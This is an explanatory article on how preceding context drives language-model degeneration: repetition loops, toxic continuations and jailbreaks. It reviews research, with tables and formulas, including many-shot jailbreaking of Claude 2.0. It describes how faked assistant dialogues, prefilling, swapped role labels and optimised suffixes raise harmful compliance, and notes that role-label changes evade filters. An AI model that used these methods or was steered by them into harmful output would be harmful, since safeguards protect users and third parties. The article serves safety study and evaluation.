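# How prompt length and preceding context change whether a language model degenerates

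## How language models continue text and how they go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each prediction depends on all the text so far, called the context, so the same model can handle a request sensibly after one stretch of text and badly after another. It may repeat a sentence endlessly, turn abusive, or carry out a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Researchers study how much the preceding text contributes to these failures and which of its properties matter.

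At each step the model takes the context and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the rule as

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and the vertical bar means "given". A separate rule, the decoding method, then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer when it is low and commoner when it is high. The program adds the chosen token to the context and runs the model again.

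The formula uses the tokens a person typed and the tokens the model generated in the same way, so a badly chosen word becomes part of the input for every later word.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", where the model can copy from the earlier sentence. A toy example shows how much changing a single word can affect the probabilities when the length stays fixed. Suppose a model has only four possible next tokens; its probabilities are illustrative, not measured.

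| Next token | After "I love oranges. I love" | After "I love trains. I love" |
|---|---|---|
| oranges | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| trains | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| you | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| it | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Changing the earlier word has also changed the most likely continuation. If the model now writes "trains", the context will contain two mentions of trains, which may make a third even more likely. Holtzman and colleagues observed this kind of feedback in early models, where each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next for the vast majority of phrases they tried.

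### How a chat becomes one string

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Chat models, like other language models, only continue a sequence, which is the central point of *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of open models. The conversation starts as a list of messages, each with a role (system for standing instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model). A piece of code called a chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark its role and where it begins and ends, then joins the results.

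In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the system message tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The prompt ends with the assistant header, a marker after the user's question that opens the assistant's turn. Whatever the model writes next, up to the token that ends the turn, is its reply. Hugging Face warns that without the header, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

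The markers differ between model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists them for three families. Meta's Llama 3.1 puts the role name between a start-of-header and an end-of-header token, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 each have their own start-of-turn tokens. These tokens are the only valid sign of who is speaking, but *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can also learn other cues to a message's role, which work well enough on its training data and fail on unusual input.

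Developers can also write the first tokens of the reply, after the header, and let the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. They can use it to get structured data, for example, because a reply that begins with the opening of a structured data record will probably continue as one.

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a question as it would any other text. Lambert reports that Llama 3.1 405B Base, given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with executive orders, a gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. An aligned model has been trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Part of this training applies the same prediction objective to example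 conversations, usually counting only the errors in the assistant's replies. A later part raises the probability of responses that people or other models prefer. The aligned model still continues text, and its refusal is a continuation that training has made likely in certain contexts but that other contexts can make less likely.

### Three kinds of degeneration

Holtzman and colleagues used "degeneration" for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Loops are the easiest to recognise. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model describing the Moon wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, and then kept repeating the sentence. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that transcribe documents, still uses the term for repetitive or generic output.

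Loops became less common as models grew and training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive tokens (units of text), appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family looped in 37%. The models looped more on harder problems. Once a loop starts, the context helps sustain it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next, shifts abnormally towards the model's own recent repetitions.

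*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) extended the term "degeneration" to content, using "toxic degeneration" for cases where a model continues a text with racist, sexist or otherwise abusive language. A mild example is a model that continues a restaurant review's complaint about cold soup by calling the waiter an idiot.

The third kind is compliance with a harmful request, as when an aligned model that normally declines to write a phishing email writes one. Safety researchers usually call this a jailbreak. The label "degeneration" fits it less well, because the email may be fluent and well organised, and a base model that produced it would be doing exactly what its training rewarded. It is grouped here with loops and toxic text because in each case the model could have continued in an acceptable way or a bad one, and something in the context helped to determine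 which was likelier. The three need not share a cause, and a remedy for loops, such as a higher temperature, has no obvious bearing on phishing.

### What a study can vary

An experimenter can change four properties of the context. The first is length, the number of tokens before the point of interest. The second is content: the preceding text may be abusive, may show an assistant answering harmful questions, or may be padding unrelated to the request. The third is the position of the request, which can be near the start of the context, in the middle or at the end. The fourth is apparent authorship, which is whether the format presents a passage as the user's words or the model's own.

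The length, content, position and apparent authorship of context are hard to change one at a time. Adding a hundred examples of bad answers makes the context both longer and worse, so separating the two effects requires a comparison with harmless text of equal length. The same amount of padding leaves the request in a different place depending on whether it comes before or after the request. Prefilling presents text as the model's own and puts it directly before the next token to be predicted, so its effect could come from authorship, position or the words themselves.

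Authorship is in one respect the easiest factor to isolate, because an experimenter can relabel a passage without changing its text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which studies whether models flag errors, keeps the passage byte-identical and changes only the role tag around it.

### What a study can measure

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines. Safety work also uses the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces an answer that a judge scores as harmful. The two rates may not add up to 100%, since a model can also give an irrelevant reply or get stuck repeating itself.

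An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison that scored one response per request for one method and 392 for the other, and counted an attack as successful if any response was harmful. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They also sampled 50 answers per request from Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, at high temperature with no attack, and found a success rate of 83%. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request.

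Two other measures use probabilities directly and need no judge. The negative log-likelihood of a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it, so lower means more likely. In the toy table, "oranges" scores $-\ln 0.50 \approx 0.69$ after the sentence about oranges and $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$ after the sentence about trains. The score of a longer text is the sum of its tokens' scores. Such a measure can detect a shift in probability too small to change any sampled answer. But it covers only the wording the researcher chose, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

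KL divergence compares two whole distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is about 1.04 for the two columns of the table, and all of that comes from "oranges" and "trains" because the other two tokens have the same probabilities in both columns. Safety researchers more often give the same context to two models, such as an aligned model and its base model, and compute the divergence at each position in a response. The results show where training changed the model's predictions, but a large value does not indicate whether the change made the output safer.

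Counting toxic or harmful answers requires a way to score them. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, an automated classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, and treated text scoring above 0.5 as toxic. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of human-written documents but on only 80% of a sample of machine-written ones. Such classifiers also overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English.

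The simplest way to score harmful compliance is with a keyword judge. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one that counts a response as a success if it is at least ten characters long, is not an error or block message from the provider, and contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases. This method is quick and repeatable, and it catches standard refusals. But it mislabels replies that apologise and then comply as refusals, and refusals in unusual words as successes. It also counts a page of one repeated sentence as a success, which is a serious defect in any study where long or strange contexts might produce loops.

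*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines a model judge as a second language model prompted with instructions for reaching a verdict. A judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but its verdicts are also affected by things other than harm. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes to an answer, such as to its style, could raise the proportion of harmful answers missed by a judge by as much as 0.24.

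*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a harsher result. It checked four automated judges against 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. One attack, which tries many small variations of a prompt until a judge flags an answer, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for false alarms. Combining several judges did not solve the problem. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that a judge would probably have scored correctly. The audit is therefore good evidence that a judge's verdict of "harmful" should be treated with suspicion, but weaker evidence about how accurate judges are across all answers.

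Even a fairly accurate judge can create a difference where none exists. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It catches 90% of harmful answers from one system and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones; for the other system the figures are 76% and 16%. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%.

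The same arithmetic applies when comparing one model in two contexts. If a longer context changes the length or style of the answers, it may also change the judge's errors, and part of the measured effect of context would then come from the scoring. A study that checks its judge separately in each condition is more useful than one that reports only the judge's overall accuracy.

### Whether the first few tokens matter most

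Several safety researchers hold that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. If safe behaviour depends mostly on those tokens, an aligned model should differ greatly from its base model at the start of a response and much less soon after. Replacing the first words of a refusal should also make the model comply much more often than putting the same replacement words in the user's message. Training a model to refuse partway through a response should make it harder to steer into unsafe behaviour.

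It would count against the idea if a model started to comply and then reliably stopped, if the divergence stayed large deep into the response, or if disturbing a response partway through worked as well as disturbing its start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the weakness does extend beyond the opening, as in the last case.

Two results from unusual training methods suggest that shallow alignment is avoidable, though it may still be the normal outcome of standard training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before answering it. Its aligned and unaligned versions diverge most around the point of decision, not at the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppresses unsafe tokens well into the response.

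A lower refusal rate with a long context doesn't show that the context affects the answer beyond its opening. The context may only have made the model less likely to open with a refusal, in which case the outcome still depends on the first tokens. A sharper test varies the earlier context while holding the opening of the response fixed, then varies the opening while holding the context fixed, and compares how much each changes the rest of the answer.

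## Sampling tests with toxic prompts and repeated sentences

The simplest way to learn how a context affects a model is to give the model that context many times and count the bad continuations. Gehman and colleagues established this method in 2020 with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings. They took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. For each prompt, every model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens.

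The first reported measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The second, toxicity probability, is the chance that at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. The five models were base models of the time. One of them, CTRL, takes a control token that sets the kind of text it writes, and CTRL-Wiki is the same model with the token for Wikipedia.

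| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Even after non-toxic prompts, every model had a probability near or above 0.5 of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce GPT-2's 0.48. Its 0.88 for toxic prompts would require about 8% under the same assumption. Real prompts vary in risk, so the true average chances per continuation are higher.

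More than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences, because half of the sentences the prompts came from were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the prompts were. Some of the harmless-looking prompts that led all five models to produce highly toxic text ended just after an opening quotation mark or partway through a phrase, as in "full of".

Still, the prompt matters. With no prompt, GPT-2's toxicity probability over 25 samples was 0.33. CTRL-Wiki was much less toxic than the other models without a prompt, but the table shows it was nearly as toxic as they were when continuing a dozen tokens of web text.

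Du, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *GLaM*, plotted the toxicity of continuations against that of their prompts instead of dividing the prompts at 0.5. They used their 1.2-trillion-parameter model, built at Google, to sample 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts from the same collection. The toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts, while the human-written continuations became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic. Du and colleagues link the difference to the strong influence of prompts on large models, which sometimes repeat phrases from the prompt.

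The contrast with human writers is partly an artefact of the collection, which by design contains many sentences that are toxic as a whole but have a mild first half, so the second half has to supply the toxicity. The rise in the model's own curve does not depend on that comparison, and it appeared elsewhere too. *Scaling Language Models*, the 2021 paper on DeepMind's Gopher family, reports that larger models matched the toxicity of their prompts more closely, up to about 7 billion parameters, where the effect levelled off. It also reports that toxicity without a prompt was low and did not increase with model size.

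Sampling of this kind measures rates well, so it is useful for comparing prompts or models, but it doesn't show why a model degenerates. A toxic prompt differs from a mild one in topic, source and style as well as in rudeness. A model that continues it rudely may be copying words, keeping up a tone or reproducing what an angry speaker said next.

Rates from base models are also a poor guide to those from aligned models. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) sampled from 62 models in up to 17 languages. The correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation was 0.65 in base models and 0.49 in models trained on preferences. In the preference-trained models, it fell to 0.16 among highly toxic prompts. Their continuations matched the tone of mild prompts fairly well, but among toxic prompts, more toxic ones mostly did not lead to more toxic continuations.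 The models are now old, and continuing a web page is an odd test for a chat assistant.

### Toxicity and the length of the text

No published study appears to vary a prompt's length while holding its toxicity fixed. The closest evidence is a comparison between two sets of prompts. Jain and colleagues split whole documents instead of sentences to make prompts of about 400 tokens, and these drew more toxic text than RTP-LX, a set of short prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with human translations. They think the greater length is the likely reason, but the two sets also contain different text from different sources, which could explain the result instead. In support, they cite work on many-shot prompting, where harmful answers become more likely along a power law as harmful examples accumulate, but the text added there is itself harmful.

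The classifier complicates any such comparison. *GLM-130B* (2022), a paper on a Chinese and English model, notes that Perspective API scores seem to rise with sentence length, so its evaluation scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation. Length also complicates the scoring of prompts. A short insult and a long document containing one insult could receive the same score, and it isn't obvious that they should count as equally toxic.

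More is known about the length of the continuation. In *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) grouped continuations by length and found that average toxicity fell as they got longer. They suggest that the prompts push the model towards toxic text, and that this influence weakens as the output gets further from the prompt. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The length of each continuation depended on when the model ended it, and text that ends early may differ in other ways. The longest continuations had only 20 tokens, and all three models were already being steered away from toxicity. Scoring successive stretches of the same long continuation would be a better test.

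In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT 20 requests for insults, with or without a target number of words. Answers with no target averaged 20 words and a toxicity score of 0.478. The average score was 0.463 with a target of 100 words and 0.382 with a target of 500. To test whether the classifier simply gives longer text lower scores, they joined 25 copies of each short answer and scored the result. The scores rose slightly, so the classifier's response to length does not explain the fall.

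However, a 500-word answer may score lower as a whole than a 20-word one and still contain more insults, because it has more harmless text between them. The experiment varied the length of the response, so it did not test the effect of a long prompt.

### How a repetition loop forms

Loops allow a tidier experiment than toxicity does, because a researcher can build the context from exact copies and follow a single probability. Xu and colleagues took a sentence, repeated it 100 times and fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. For each copy they computed the average probability of the sentence's tokens:

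$$\mathrm{TP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}P(x_l \mid n\ \text{earlier copies},\ x_1,\dots,x_{l-1})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $x_l$ is the token at position $l$. $\mathrm{TP}_0$ is the average for the first copy. They also recorded the share of tokens that had become both more likely than in the first copy and the model's top choice, since greedy decoding would pick those tokens.

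One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens when the sentence was repeated. The average probability rose with almost every added copy until it levelled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences that were more likely at the start. Strings of random tokens also became more probable, but by less. Consecutive repeated sentences are rare in human writing, making up only 0.02% of the Wikipedia text used for training.

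These results suggest how a loop forms under greedy decoding:

1. The model writes a sentence with a high probability.
2. That sentence is now in the context. When a later sentence starts in the same way, the tokens of the earlier one become likelier still.
3. Once they are the top choice at every position, the model writes the whole sentence again.
4. Each new copy raises the probabilities further, and greedy decoding has no way to leave.

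Random sampling can escape a repetition loop, but the chance of escape shrinks quickly as the repeated tokens become more probable. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the model completes another copy about once in a thousand tries. At 0.9 it does so 35% of the time, and at 0.99, 90%.

Larger models were more prone to copy random text. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT, with up to 65 billion parameters. After repeated copies, the models gave even random sequences a probability close to one. The researchers suggest that the size of the models and of their training data explains the difference from the earlier result.

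They also found that the effect does not require whole sentences to repeat. They kept two tokens fixed across a series of otherwise random sequences and measured the probability of the second token given the first. When the two were adjacent, this probability rose from about zero to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, regardless of the size of the gap. The context also grew longer in these tests, but more random text would be unlikely to favor one particular token, so the effect must come mainly from the recurring pair.

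Such copying helps a model predict its training data. Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. Copying also helps a model pick up the format of a few worked examples and answer a multiple-choice question with a letter instead of a remark. It resembles autoregressive consistency, a model's general tendency to continue in line with what it has already written.

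### Why loops start and why they last

Self-reinforcement better explains why a loop continues than why it starts. To separate the two, Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, produced the same loops in two ways. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia models, a family of open base models, continue them with greedy decoding. Repetition followed in 82% of cases. For each loop, they then wrote a second prompt that contained the repeated phrase twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated text.

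After ordinary text, the model gave the repeating tokens a high probability from the first cycle. After the copied phrases, this probability started much lower and then rose steeply. Two attention heads, separate units of the attention mechanism, promoted repetition in both cases, but after ordinary text they peaked only once the output contained about two copies. Many other heads also contributed a little to the loops that followed ordinary text, whereas after the copied phrases some heads promoted tokens that would have ended the loop.

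Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than the copying mechanism starts a natural loop, and that the copying mechanism contributes once there is text to copy. Part of the difference in confidence may come from selection, since they kept only the openings that led to loops. They measured each head's contribution, which is weaker evidence than removing a head and checking whether the loop stops.

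Pipis and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, OpenThinker3 1.5B, with its teacher, QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. At low temperature, the small model looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. In one case, they took the small model's reasoning up to just before its final loop and had the teacher continue from there, using greedy decoding for both models. The teacher made substantial progress and did not loop. This single example shows that the same context can lead one model to loop but not another.

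They argue that loops start when the right next step is hard to learn and an easy backward step, such as restating a fact, is available. Suppose the training text takes the backward step with probability $p$ and the right step otherwise. If the model cannot tell the right step from the other members of a set of $n$ candidates, it spreads the remaining probability evenly, and each candidate gets

$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

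With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each forward branch has probability 0.14, so greedy decoding goes backwards every time, even though the training text moved forward 70% of the time. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with the same numbers by training a small model to navigate a graph with five branches. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in about 5% of runs, whereas picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%.

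In a variant of this task, one training example in a thousand was an endless loop. The model's probability of going back to the start rose towards one as a loop continued. Without those examples, this probability stayed roughly constant, but the model still looped. So feedback from repeated text makes loops harder to escape, but loops can occur without it. Raising the temperature helped only partly. At a temperature of 1, the model still took on average 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner, because it had never learned which branch to take.

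In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to break loops by removing repeated text from the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. They found that during a loop, some attention heads concentrate on a short stretch at the end of the text, and the cache keeps supplying near-identical entries. Their method, also called LoopGuard, checks for falling variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. When several of these signs persist, it deletes the repetitive tail and keeps the opening instructions, a thin sample of the older text and some of the recent text that did not repeat.

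The LoopGuard tests used long documents and tasks designed to cause loops, such as extracting names into a strict data format. Two small models looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs with the full cache, and in 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. Part of that drop could come from the definition, which counts a run as a loop only if it nearly reaches the 2,500-token limit. But the text itself also changed, with the share of distinct tokens rising from 12% or less to 47% or more.

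Shrinking the context alone reduced looping much less. When the cache was pruned continuously, without waiting for a loop, the models still looped in about 80% of runs. Another method, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, did slightly worse than no pruning, which fits the idea that attention had settled on the repeated text. These results are stronger causal evidence than a loop rate alone, but they come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, greedy decoding and prompts chosen to make the models fail.

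These experiments don't settle whether a longer context makes loops start sooner. The closest test used speech models that listen and talk at the same time. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the recent conversation two such models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, could use. With a longer window, silence and gibberish started later, roughly in proportion to the window's length, but the start of repetition showed no clear relation to window length. Repetition depended more on what the models had just said. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. Penalizing recently used words and fixing the cache together cut the share of conversations with repetition from 65% to zero for Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% for PersonaPlex.

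## Experiments that fill the context with examples of bad behaviour

Repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to write it again. Repeating a kind of behaviour has a similar effect, even when every example is worded differently. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a model's context with question-and-answer pairs of an assistant behaving badly, then added a new question and recorded the reply. Each pair is called a shot, and using tens or hundreds of them is called many-shot prompting. Earlier researchers had tried this with a handful of shots. Using hundreds became practical during 2023, when models' maximum context length grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

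The experiments covered three kinds of task. The first used malicious requests for help with things like weapons or disinformation, to test whether the model would comply. The second used yes-or-no personality questions, where the harmful answer was the one that fitted a trait such as psychopathy. The third tested whether the model would produce toxic text. The prompt gave examples in which the assistant answered harmless questions with insults, then asked another harmless question, such as whether the assistant knew anything about Cantonese opera.

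Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. The success rates on malicious requests, in percent, were as follows.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
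| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues report that, on Claude 2.0, the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. The claim about 5 shots fits the results for malicious requests well, but "consistently" overstates them, since most violent requests still failed at 205 shots. For insults, by contrast, about 8 shots were enough for a success rate of 50%, and 256 raised it above 90%. The researchers saw no plateau for malicious requests, whose longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, although the success rate for discriminatory requests rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 shots.

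"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions. About 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the psychopathic answer almost every time. Answering yes or no is a much smaller step than writing a page of instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how the other four models would have handled the malicious requests.

The researchers used Claude 2.0, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples, to score responses to the malicious requests. Its scores matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses. The near-zero success rates at low shot counts also suggest that it rarely mistook a refusal for compliance. A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded 31% of the time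 on Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in the benchmark.

### The power law

Success rates miss effects too small to change any sampled answer, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of a fixed harmful answer $a^*$ to a final question $q^*$, after $n$ example questions and answers:

$$\text{NLL}(n)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(a^*\mid q_1,a_1,\dots,q_n,a_n,q^*)\right]$$

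The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many choices of examples and final questions. In every task the average followed a power law:

$$\text{NLL}(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

$C$ sets the starting level, or how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are few examples. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly additional examples make it likelier. If $\alpha$ were zero, a thousand examples would do no more than one. $K$ is the value that the curve approaches as examples accumulate without limit, so a positive $K$ puts a ceiling on the typical probability at $e^{-K}$. When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

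$$\ln \text{NLL}(n)=\ln C-\alpha\ln n$$

which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The intercept of the line depends on $C$ and its slope on $\alpha$, and researchers usually describe a change to a model by which of the two it moves.

An invented example shows how the law behaves. Let $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, and compare $C=5$ with $C=10$. The typical probability is $e^{-\text{NLL}}$.

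| Shots | NLL with C = 5 | Typical probability with C = 5 | Typical probability with C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 2.50 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 29% | 8% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 54% | 29% |
| 256 | 0.31 | 73% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 0.16 | 86% | 73% |

Doubling $C$ makes the answer more than a hundred times less likely at one shot, but using four times as many shots offsets this. In general, doubling $C$ multiplies the number of shots needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$, so a slower-learning model with $\alpha=0.25$ would need 16 times as many.

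The law describes the probability of one particular answer, which is only loosely related to whether the model complies. Answers to the malicious requests ran to a paragraph or more, and their negative log-likelihoods were in the hundreds. The model therefore had effectively no chance of generating any one of them word for word at any shot count, even where the attack usually succeeded. The negative log-likelihood could also fall because the model had picked up the style of the examples, such as their length or numbered steps, without becoming more likely to comply. The personality questions give clearer evidence because a yes or no has hardly any style to learn.

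A pure power law also breaks down at zero shots, where it gives an infinite value. Anil and colleagues found that a bounded version fitted some of their data better, particularly when there were few examples:

$$\text{NLL}(n)=C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha}+K$$

It starts at $C+K$ with no examples, stays nearly flat while $n$ is well below the constant $n_c$, and then falls like the simpler law. The better fit may be partly due to the extra parameter, as they acknowledge.

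The same kind of curve appeared on six sets of questions unrelated to harm, including trivia and logic puzzles. The paper infers from this that many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up a task from examples without any change to its parameters. If so, it could be hard to remove the weakness without damaging that useful ability. The shared curve is some evidence for this explanation, but different mechanisms can produce similar curves, and a later law based on Bayesian inference offers another formula for them.

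Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, meaning that they learned from fewer examples. This may not hold for every task. On two sets of ordinary questions, an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters fitted a law in which size changed the floor $K$ but not the exponent.

### What the examples have to contain

The main experiments had no comparison with harmless text of equal length, but some of the other tests do separate content from length.

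In one test, the attack failed when the final question asked for something deceptive and all the examples concerned discrimination. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked as well as it did with deceptive examples. Both sets used the same numbers of examples, so quantity cannot explain the difference. Variety seems to matter because examples about discrimination alone are compatible with an assistant that only makes discriminatory remarks, whereas varied examples suggest one that answers anything. In most other categories, leaving out the matching topic weakened the attack without stopping it. In the HarmBench experiment, examples from the same category as the final question helped somewhat, mostly when there were few examples.

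*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) varied the mix of harmful and harmless examples given to multimodal models. In every model, the jailbreak success rate rose with the number of harmful examples, their share of all examples, and how strongly harmful they were. Harmless examples acted as counter-evidence. Prompt length alone would not explain why share and strength matter, but it may still contribute. Sangyeop Kim and colleagues tested that possibility with dummy text in 2025.

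Format had less effect than content. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels that mark the user and the assistant, translated them, or replaced them with other words. The curves moved up or down but kept about the same slope. If anything, the unusual labels made the attack stronger, possibly because the model's safety training had used only the standard ones. A filter that looks for the standard labels would therefore miss versions of the attack that work at least as well.

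Combining many-shot prompting with a second attack gave mixed results. Adding an attack that sets the model's instructions against each other raised the success rate at every length tested. Appending a string of characters optimised by a search algorithm greatly increased the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but had much less effect in long contexts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the string works only at particular positions. When they optimised it with ten examples in the prompt, its effect no longer depended strongly on position.

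### Training models to resist

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law as models went through the two standard stages of training, supervised learning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. Both stages raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely at any given number of shots, but neither reduced the exponent. In the invented example, raising the intercept corresponds to changing $C=5$ to $C=10$, which an attacker can offset by using four times as many examples if they fit in the context window.

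Training aimed directly at the attack did no better. The researchers gave the model prompts with up to 10 shots, mixing harmful and harmless examples, and trained it to end every one with a harmless answer. They then tested it with up to 30 shots. The intercept rose again and the exponent barely moved. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same result. After the supervised training, examples of bad behaviour still made bad answers more likely. Examples of good behaviour no longer made good answers more likely, presumably because the model already gave them.

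A higher intercept could be enough to protect a model that accepts only short contexts. But Anil and colleagues point out that a second attack can lower the intercept again, which reduces the number of shots needed.

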